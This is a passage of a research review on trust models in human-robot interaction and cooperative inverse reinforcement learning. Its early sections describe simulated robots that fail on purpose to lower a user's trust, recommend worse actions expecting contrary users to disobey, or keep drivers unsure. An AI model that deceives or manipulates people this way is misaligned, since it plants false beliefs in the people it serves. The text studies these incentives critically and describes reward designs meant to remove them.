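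### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then computed what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. The expected reward for letting it try is now 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the robot does better if the human doesn't trust it with the glass. With only its ordinary actions, the robot reaches for the glass first, while her trust is still low. When Chen and colleagues also let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, the best policy was to start with the can to test her trust. If she intervenes, her trust is probably low already, and the robot goes for the glass. If she lets it take the can, it fails on purpose with the bottles so that she will step in when it reaches for the glass.

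In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure with people, so nobody knows whether real users would react as the model predicts.

Failing with all three bottles reduces the total reward by at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot (0.9 ÷ 7.8). With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the loss could reach 3, and the required drop would be 38 points.

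Whether the robot is serving her or manipulating her depends on whether her beliefs count as well as the task outcome. She wants the glass intact and trusted the robot too much with it, so the deliberate failures help her as measured by the task reward. But they correct her opinion of how the robot handles glasses by giving her a false opinion of how it handles bottles. The model does not count this as a loss, because the reward has no term for her beliefs and trust is one number for all objects. The action set also rules out more honest solutions. The arm cannot warn her about the glass because it cannot speak, and it cannot leave the glass to her because it has to reach for every object eventually.

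The learned dynamics also assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who noticed that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose would probably stop treating its failures as evidence of clumsiness.

### What the designers reward

Changing the reward can remove the incentive to mislead. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a human whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites that may contain a threat. The more she trusts the robot, the more likely she is to follow its advice. The paper compares two models of what she does when she doesn't follow it. In one, she uses her own judgement, and in the other, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

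With the contrary human and a reward that counts only injuries and time, a distrusted robot recommends the action it considers worse because it expects her to do the opposite. Its policy even favours losing more trust, since a person who reliably disobeys is as useful as one who reliably obeys. Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust, which shrinks as the mission goes on. The bonus mostly removed this behaviour, except near the end of the mission. When trust starts low, the bonus also lowers the mission score. With an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33, the average score fell from −768 to −833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The robot did not manipulate the human who uses her own judgement, even without the bonus, so the incentive to manipulate came from the reward and the human model together.

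A robot rewarded for being trusted can also gain trust by hiding its failures. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) rewards accurate beliefs instead. For each action, the robot's bonus is the overlap between the chances of success and failure the human expects and the true ones. If she thinks the robot succeeds with glasses 90% of the time and the truth is 10%, the overlap is min(0.9, 0.1) + min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.2. It would rise to 1 if she learned the truth. Faking failures with bottles would reduce the overlap for bottles, and so the robot's bonus.

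Lee and colleagues' robot can still signal that it cannot do something, but it does not have to cause a real failure. In a shopping task, it hovered above sweets that it could not pick up. Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Teams with this robot earned more in the last three of five rounds than teams with a standard planner (p = 0.002), and participants trusted it more (p = 0.037). The standard planner also lacked a model of the human's abilities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

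Human and robot may also want different things. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, the robot is a car that must merge in front of a human driver, and its designers choose how much weight it gives to being transparent versus keeping her unsure whether it will yield. Thirty people drove 20 merges against each of three versions. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the transparent car, 2 for the unpredictable one, and 3 for one that switched between the two behaviors. The switching car held drivers back about as effectively as the unpredictable one. Because the switching car succeeds by slowing the driver down, its influence is hard to describe as helping her.

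### Learning how she weighs the risks

Chen and colleagues told participants what each outcome was worth. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, instead let each person weigh the danger of injury against lost time in her own way. Their robot recommends whether to send an armoured vehicle into a site before she enters. It learns her weights by inverse reinforcement learning, with a human model that includes trust:

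P(she accepts the advice) = t + (1 − t) p

Here t is her trust, between 0 and 1, and p is the Boltzmann probability that she would have chosen the recommended action anyway.

A trusting human's agreement is weak evidence about her values. Suppose p is 0.73 if she mainly cares about safety and 0.27 if she mainly cares about time, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. If t = 0 and she accepts the advice, the robot's belief that she mainly cares about safety rises to 0.73. If t = 0.8, it rises only to 0.53. If she refuses, it falls to 0.27 in both cases, because the factor 1 − t cancels out.

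In simulation, a mismatch between the robot's weights and the human's lowered trust substantially when 70% of sites held a threat, but much less when 30% did. Trust was also generally low when the robot and the human had matching weights that made both extremely cautious, because the robot maximised expected reward while the simulated human judged each recommendation by its outcome. The robot's caution looked to the human like a waste of time at most of the safer sites.

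Bhat and colleagues then had 24 students complete three missions of 40 sites each, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. One robot used fixed weights. The second learned the student's weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still planned with its own. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them as its own.

| Robot | Average trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Team performance |
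|---|---|---|---|
| Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learns but keeps its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Learns and adopts her weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

The third robot earned significantly more trust than the other two. Students also found the work less frustrating and thought they had performed better. However, Bhat and colleagues scored team performance by each student's own stated priorities and found no significant differences. They suggest that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made similar choices whichever robot advised them. If so, the third robot gained trust by recommending what students would have done anyway, rather than by giving better advice.

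### When performance is hard to see

These models assume that the human can tell how well the robot has done, but she may not notice a wrong answer as easily as a broken glass. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with chatbots that discussed reasoning questions with people over five conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the unreliable chatbot was no less persuasive. Reliance also tended to start high and fall after visible errors, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot had to build trust through successes. A model fitted to table clearing would therefore poorly predict how people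 come to trust an adviser whose answers they cannot check.

Even for physical tasks, estimates of trust dynamics vary. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) fitted a model with two trust levels to data from 33 people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves, and estimated that trust starts high with probability 0.82. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), based on 16 people online, estimates that trust starts low with probability 0.94, possibly because participants had seen failures in practice trials. Mangalindan and colleagues also found that success at an easy task did not restore low trust, while success at a hard one restored it with probability 0.64. By these estimates, moving bottles first would not gain the trust of someone who already distrusted the robot.

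### Asking for help

Mangalindan and colleagues' robot can also ask its supervisor to take over, which gives it an honest alternative to failing on purpose. A request scores 1, a successful attempt 3, a failed attempt −4, and an attempt that she interrupts 0. The robot succeeds at hard tasks 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt scores 1.25 on average. She lets it continue with probability 0.94 if her trust is high and 0.43 if it is low, so the expected score for trying is 1.18 or 0.54, respectively. Trying has a higher expected score than asking when the robot's belief that her trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The full POMDP solution has almost exactly the same threshold, so the robot's decision depends mainly on whether she will interrupt now, and very little on how asking affects her later trust.

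In a test with 18 other people, this policy had a median score of 84, against 69 for a policy that ignored trust and made no requests. Participants also reported more trust after working with it (p = 0.034). In the model, some of this comes from the requests themselves, since a request at a hard task restores low trust with an estimated probability of 0.13. But the uncertainty of that estimate is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero.

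A request is useful only if the person can help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, therefore put two other variables in the hidden state, the operator's expertise and whether her help would speed up the task at that moment. Their robot explores difficult terrain and sometimes gets stuck, and the operator can guide it by placing waypoints on a map. The robot uses a neural network's summary of recent observations in place of an explicit belief. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

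Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object detections. The robot explored 678 square metres on average with the learned policy, compared with 596 when a fixed rule triggered requests and 569 when it made no requests. The learned policy made 10.7 requests per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule, and participants reported the lowest workload with it. Most participants were novices, so the study provides little evidence on whether the robot adapts to experts. In simulation, the policy outperformed the fixed rule with both novices and experts.

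The robot made fewer requests even though its reward favoured making more. It earns 1 point for progress it makes alone and at least 6 for a request that leads to helpful guidance, with no separate penalty for taking the operator's time. A robot that optimised this reward more thoroughly might learn to ask for help it did not need.

Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though the fixed rule had the highest average rating. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its requests were easier to understand because they came when the robot had visibly stopped.

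## A human who knows the reward and a robot that does not

In the hidden-goal and trust models, only the robot plans. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player who also plans. Its model, CIRL, was the first assistance game.

### The rules of the game

A CIRL game is a tuple (S, {AH, AR}, T, {Θ, R}, P0, γ). The states S, the two players' actions AH and AR, the dynamics T and the discount factor γ are those of any Markov game. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aH, aR; θ) is the reward that both players receive. P0(s0, θ) is a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter. Play goes as follows:

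1. Chance draws s0 and θ from P0. The human sees θ and the robot does not. θ stays the same for the whole game.
2. Both players observe the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Each player sees what the other did, and both receive R(s, aH, aR; θ).
4. Chance draws the next state from T, and play returns to step 2.

Everything except θ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. This includes the state, both players' past actions, the dynamics, the form of the reward function and the prior over θ. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because those could reveal θ. Since the robot has no private information, the human can always work out what the robot believes about θ.

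The definition therefore includes four of the five assumptions about the human listed at the start. The other assumption, that she can predict the robot, comes from searching for the best pair of policies.

### Coffee for her, not for the robot

A robot that watches a person in the morning could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that she wants coffee. If it adopted the inferred reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. If the reward parameter θ assigns a value of 1 to her having coffee, the robot receives 1 for bringing her a cup and nothing for having one itself.

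Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a deeper problem in IRL's assumption that the human acts as if alone. A person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is not teaching it well, because the robot never learns where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. Someone who wanted a useful assistant would show it these things, and a useful assistant might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

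CIRL has no separate reward for teaching or asking. The human teaches if a better-informed robot will later gain her more reward than she gives up by teaching now, and the robot asks for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ represents a goal state and the human is part of the environment.

### Paperclips and staples

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and a robot then does it alone. Modelled as a CIRL game, this has a learning phase, in which the person and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a tiny example with one action in each phase.

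A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to the human, so each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

On its turn, the robot will get no more evidence about θ, so it should act as if θ were m, the mean of its belief. Its expected reward is 90(1 − m) for staples, 90m for paperclips and 50 for the mixed batch. The mixed batch is best if m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

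If the human acts as an expert, which here means maximising the reward from her own turn, she makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response is to use IRL. When it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It expects a reward of 67.5 from 90 staples and 50 from the mixed batch, so it makes staples. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

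Now suppose θ is 0.49 and the human knows how the robot will respond.

| She makes | Her items are worth | Robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

An expert would make two staples. Making one of each product instead lowers the reward from her own turn by 0.02 but raises the total reward by 4.08, because the robot can infer that she values the two products almost equally.

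The same comparison gives her best action for every θ. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each and making two paperclips are equally good at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

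If the robot expects her to follow this new rule, it draws different conclusions but acts the same way. If she makes one of each, the robot now infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the mean is still 0.5. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 41/92, and the mean falls to 0.22, so the robot still makes staples. Each policy is then a best response to the other. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a pair a pedagogic equilibrium.

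The human does not always signal when she would prefer the mixed batch. At θ = 0.445, 50 of each is worth 0.05 more to her than 90 staples, but the signal itself would lose her 0.11 in reward, so she makes two staples.

The example proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one. People who understand how such a robot learns therefore have a reason to violate that expectation. But teaching adds little in this example. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69.27 if the human teaches and 69 if she acts as an expert.

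### Demonstrations on a grid

The benefit was much larger in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each trial, the human moved through a grid, starting from the centre, while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and moved on its own. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring how close the square was to a different location. Both players knew the locations, but only the human knew the weights, θ.

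The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of the human choosing a route rises exponentially with the route's total reward. In one of the two kinds of demonstration that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the simulated human acted as an expert, maximising her own reward during the demonstration. In one example, she went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else.

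The instructive human took the robot's learning into account. Computing her exact best response would have been too expensive, so she chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φθ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the route, φθ is the total the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ, and η sets how much she cares about teaching. The first term is the reward she collects along the route. The second penalises routes that would mislead the robot, which infers the weights by matching feature totals. In the same example, she visited both areas of high reward.

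The comparison used 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The main measure was regret, the difference between what the robot could have earned if it had known θ and what it did earn. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

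With 10 features, instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 73% but reduced the error in the inferred rewards by only 13%. The robot can apparently do well despite being wrong about much of the reward function, as long as it is right about the parts that determine where it should go.

The results also depended on a parameter, similar to β in the Boltzmann model, that sets how rational the robot expects the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different values of θ predict the same optimal route, so the human cannot show it which one is hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes, where the robot allowed for some mistakes and she could use small departures from the optimal route as signals.

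All the humans in these tests were simulated, and the one who chose her route to teach the robot knew exactly how it would interpret that route. The experiment therefore shows how much a teacher with that knowledge can gain, even when the robot does not expect to be taught. It provides no evidence that real people would choose such routes.

### One coordinator instead of two players

In the grid experiment, the robot's learning method was fixed and only the human adapted to it. Finding an optimal policy pair requires choosing both policies together, which is usually very hard when two players have private information. The general model is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which each player receives its own observations and has to track what the other may have seen and may believe. Finding the best policies is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time, meaning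 that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a POMDP with one decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule δ, which assigns an action to every possible θ. In a cooking task, the rule might be "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". She applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator then sees her action and updates the belief:

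b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × [δ(θ) = aH],

where the bracket equals 1 if the rule assigns the observed action to θ and 0 otherwise.

The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states, or 10,000 with 1,000 world states and 10 possible rewards. For every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward, so solving the POMDP also gives the optimal pair.

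The reduction also shows that the players need to remember only the current belief b about θ, as in any POMDP. The coordinator and the robot see the same events, so they have the same belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's has the form πR(s, b) and the human's has the form πH(s, b, θ).

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the likelihood of an action depends on the human's entire policy, so the robot needs to know that policy to update its belief about θ. For example, if she makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot can infer that θ is exactly 0.5 if she acts as an expert, but only that it is between 0.446 and 0.554 if she teaches.

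The drawback of the reduction is that it gives the coordinator a huge set of actions. Each action pairs one of |AH|^|Θ| decision rules with one of the robot's |AR| actions. With 5 human actions and 10 possible rewards, there are 5^10 rules, or about 9.8 million. An eleventh possible reward would multiply the number by five.

### One choice per reward

Malik and colleagues found that the coordinator does not have to search through these rules. Their method starts from standard POMDP algorithms, which work backwards from the last step to build conditional plans for the robot. A plan σ = (aR, v) specifies the robot's current action aR and a plan v(aH) to follow after each possible human action aH. For each plan, the algorithms store an α-vector, which lists the plan's expected reward in every hidden state.

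In most POMDPs, no player knows the hidden state, so nobody could act on a single entry of that list. The human in CIRL does know it. If s now stands for the full hidden state, including θ, what she can expect from action aH under the robot's plan σ is

QH(s, aH, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aH, aR) α_v(aH)(s′), with the sum over s′.

The algorithm has already computed the α-vectors on the right, so it can find her best action directly. The modified Bellman update is

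α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over aH of QH(s, aH, σ).

Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the human would do under one θ has no effect on her reward under another, so the best decision rule consists of the best action for each θ. With 5 actions and 10 rewards, the algorithm compares 50 values in each world state instead of considering 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting robot policy is still optimal, and that each step of the calculation needs less time and memory by a factor of |AH|^|Θ|.

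The change also removes the need to assume that the human always chooses her best action. Replacing the maximum with an average over πH(aH | QH) allows her to be Boltzmann-rational or to follow any other rule that depends on her Q-values.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game in which human and robot each prepare one ingredient or wait at every step, and both receive 1 if they complete the dish she wants. With two ingredients, an exact algorithm took the following times to find the optimal robot policy:

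| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified version was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. The coordinator in that game has only 81 possible actions, but the number of conditional plans grows so quickly that even 81 was nearly too many. With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

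The modified update also improved the approximate algorithms that larger games need. One of these algorithms computes values only for a sample of beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, it had found a policy worth 0 with the standard update and a policy worth 0.9025, the maximum, with the modified update. The modified update also let it reach the maximum with six and seven ingredients. Another algorithm, which estimates values from random simulations, scored 0.43 with the standard update and 0.63 with the modified one on a game with four ingredients and four recipes, though results varied widely between runs.

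The largest cooking game had about 10 billion states, but the problems were still simple. In another test, a human and a Mars rover collected rock samples whose scientific value only the human knew. The modified version took up to two hours to solve a grid of 25 squares with four rocks, where each player could move two squares per turn. The standard versions ran out of memory once the rover could move more than one square per turn.

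### Waiting as a signal

These solutions show how an optimal pair behaves in a less artificial task than making office supplies. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the team has two rounds. The robot starts with meat because both dishes need it.

A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty chooses at random among the ingredients her dish needs. Many of these suit both dishes, so the robot may still be unsure in the second round, when a wrong guess ruins the meal. In the optimal pair of policies that Malik and colleagues found, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, and they can finish the sandwich in the second round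 by adding one unit of bread each.

In tests with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes, a human and robot who followed the optimal pair of policies always prepared the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the reward, they failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. They trained four robots with four recipes, each for a different simulated human. The human either taught the robot or acted as if alone, and was either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. They then paired every robot with every human.

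| Human's actual behaviour | Right dish, average over the four robots |
|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 94% |
| Teaches, Boltzmann-rational | 91% |
| Acts as if alone, perfectly rational | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, Boltzmann-rational | 41% |

The human's behaviour affected success much more than the kind of human the robot was trained for. Three of the four robots averaged success rates between 76% and 77%, and the fourth averaged 66%. A rational human who taught succeeded every time, even with a robot trained for a rational human who acted as if alone. In this game, most of the benefit of the optimal pair came from her choice of informative actions, and the robot did not have to be trained to expect them. Her mistakes also did less harm when she taught. Boltzmann-rational errors then lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 29 when she did not teach.

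### An agreement in advance

An optimal policy pair is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reduction to a POMDP assumes someone can program both players to follow a set policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that optimal pairs may still help train people to be better teachers, and leave open how two independent players could arrive at compatible policies.

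The office supplies example shows what can go wrong when the human and robot have not agreed on a code. Suppose they both use a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". Neither can do better by changing policy alone, so these policies are also mutual best responses. At θ = 0.2, the pair earns 72.4, slightly less than the 73.6 it earns with the natural code. But if the human uses the natural code while the robot uses the reversed one, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is 19.6.

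In that case, one code is at least slightly better than the other. Hadfield-Menell describes games with several optimal pairs that contradict each other. Suppose the human demonstrates a route in a place without lava, and the robot must later choose between a region with lava and one without. Whether she likes or dislikes lava, two of the routes she could demonstrate are equally good for her. The players could agree that the left route means she likes lava and the right route means she dislikes it, or the other way round. Both agreements are optimal, and the definition of the game gives no reason to choose one over the other. If each player follows a different agreement, the robot enters the lava exactly when she dislikes it.

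Human and robot can sometimes learn to coordinate instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-step assistance game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The robot sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. The paper gives each player a learning algorithm. The human uses the values of θ so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player, then follows her own and rarely changes it. The robot learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions gets the most reward.

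Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to be intractable. A faster version of the method requires the players to agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into robot policies.

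Learning can therefore replace an agreement about what each action means, but only if the robot sees the rewards and the players have many rounds in which to make mistakes. The 2016 game does not meet these conditions. The human also has to run the algorithm designed for her, so the guarantee does not cover people who learn in their own way.

A designer who is unsure whether the human will teach the robot is safer assuming that the human will not. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a robot that wrongly makes this assumption earns at least as much reward as one that wrongly expects to be taught.

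## A human who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught

A human who wants to teach a robot has to predict what it will infer from her actions. If the robot expects her to teach, its inference depends on how it thinks she chose those actions, so she has to consider what it believes about her. The robot then has to consider what she believes about that, and so on. An optimal policy pair avoids this regress because the human and robot agree on both policies before play begins. Without such an agreement, they need another way to end the regress.

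Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of behaviours that are consistent with each other. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she takes into account what her actions will teach the robot. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions on the assumption that she chose them this way, much as a listener interprets a hint. In slightly adapted notation, the human's policy and the robot's belief update are

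πH(aH | s, b, aR; θ) ∝ exp( β Q(s, b, aH, aR; θ) )

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πH(aH | s, b, aR; θ)

The human sees the robot's action aR before choosing her own. Q is the team's expected total reward, which depends on the robot's new belief b′. But b′ depends on her policy, and her policy depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, a set of values that satisfies all these relations at once. A program can find it by working backwards from the last step, as for a POMDP.

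In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach, and for soup the robot also has to purée the tomatoes. On her second turn, the human waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot that uses standard IRL fails to infer the right dish from the same actions.

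Fisac and colleagues also simulated a game with four recipes. These are the shares of games in which the team made the right dish:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone, robot uses IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The simulated humans behaved exactly as the robot assumed, and they always knew the robot's belief. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption. Its simulated human tracks 100 guesses about the robot's belief and gives more weight to those that best explain the robot's actions. In cooking and grid games, the robot learned her preferences better than with a method that ignored her estimate. But knowing the robot's belief did not guarantee that she would correct it. With β = 10, her estimate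 matched the robot's belief after about 80 steps, compared with 140 for β = 5, yet the robot ended up less sure of her true preference.

### Two shapes from four blocks

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stops the regress by cutting it off after four levels:

- The literal human acts as if alone.
- The literal robot uses IRL, assuming a literal human.
- The pedagogic human anticipates how the literal robot will respond to her.
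- The pragmatic robot assumes a pedagogic human.

The paper's example is a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. The human wants to build either a wide shape or an L, each made of four blocks, and the robot does not know which. The first two moves leave a stack of two blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks beside the stack, while the L needs one beside it and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

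Let b be the robot's prior belief that she wants the wide shape. A perfectly rational literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the L, the side and the top are equally good, so she chooses each half the time. When the literal robot sees her place a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

b′ = b × 1 / ( b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½ ) = 2b / (1 + b).

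If b is 0.2, b′ is only 1/3. The formula gives the highest belief the literal robot can reach after one such action, which the paper calls an inference ceiling. A less rational human who wanted the wide shape would sometimes put a block on top by mistake, so a block at the side would be weaker evidence for that shape.

More generally, suppose the true goal has k optimal actions, the rival goal has m, and the human takes an action that is optimal for both. The ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is below 1. If the two goals have the same optimal actions, the belief does not change. This happens with the first block, which every shape needs.

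The ceiling can determine the outcome of the block game. After the human places a block at the side, the robot expects the last two blocks to earn 2b′ in total if it also chooses the side, and 2(1 − b′) if it chooses the top. It therefore chooses the side only if b′ is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is lower, it completes the L with a block on top. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and completed it with a block at the side. So when b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape gets the L whatever she does.

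### How anticipation removes the ceiling

The pedagogic human chooses between side and top by considering how the literal robot will respond. The paper makes this imagined robot Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes takes the worse action. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the robot, it follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. Her expected rewards are:

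| Her action | She wants the wide shape | She wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should place the block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the L. The two actions are no longer equally good for the L, because a block on top makes the robot more likely to finish it correctly. The pragmatic robot can work this out too. If she is perfectly rational, a block at the side now proves that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely the robot thought that shape was before.

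This argument depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it always took the action it considered better, it would build the L whichever action she took. Both of her actions would be worth 0 if she wanted the wide shape and 2 if she wanted the L, so she would have no reason to prefer one to the other. If the imagined robot makes very few mistakes, the difference in value between her actions is tiny, and only an almost perfectly rational human would act on it. With a β of 1 for the imagined robot, a human β of about 2.7 is enough for a block at the side to raise the pragmatic robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.5. With a robot β of 10, the human β would have to be about 545.

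People are unlikely to be that sensitive to small differences in reward, but they might still find "side means wide, top means L" a natural code. The paper compares it to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people choose without discussion because it stands out. Fisac and colleagues had left open how players would choose among several possible codes. Starting from what a literal human would do favours the natural code.

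One round of this reasoning produces an optimal policy pair if the game is "action-separable" at the current state and belief. This requires two things:

- No action is best for the pedagogic human under more than one goal.
- Signalling is free, so that the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The block game meets both conditions, since the team earns the full 2 for either shape. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next turn on, which is usually optimistic but is correct here because the robot knows the goal after one action. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

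The paperclip game meets neither condition, because the human has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ and sometimes gives up reward to send a signal. The paper leaves open what to do when one action is best under several goals.

Its numerical tests match the theory. As the human becomes more rational, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b / (1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1. No people took part, so the tests provide no evidence that anyone would signal this way.

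### If she is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can misread a literal human. If she wants the L and happens to place her block at the side, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the wide shape. With b = 0.2 and perfectly rational players, the average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs have the same order in every game with a shared reward, though some may tie. Their proof has three steps:

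1. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal robot, because its policy is a best response to her.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because she chooses her actions with that robot in mind.
3. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic robot, because its policy is a best response to her.

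The worst pair is therefore a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the block game with b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns more on average than the literal robot if over half of people teach. With b = 0.01, it does so only if over 98% teach.

### What people do when they teach

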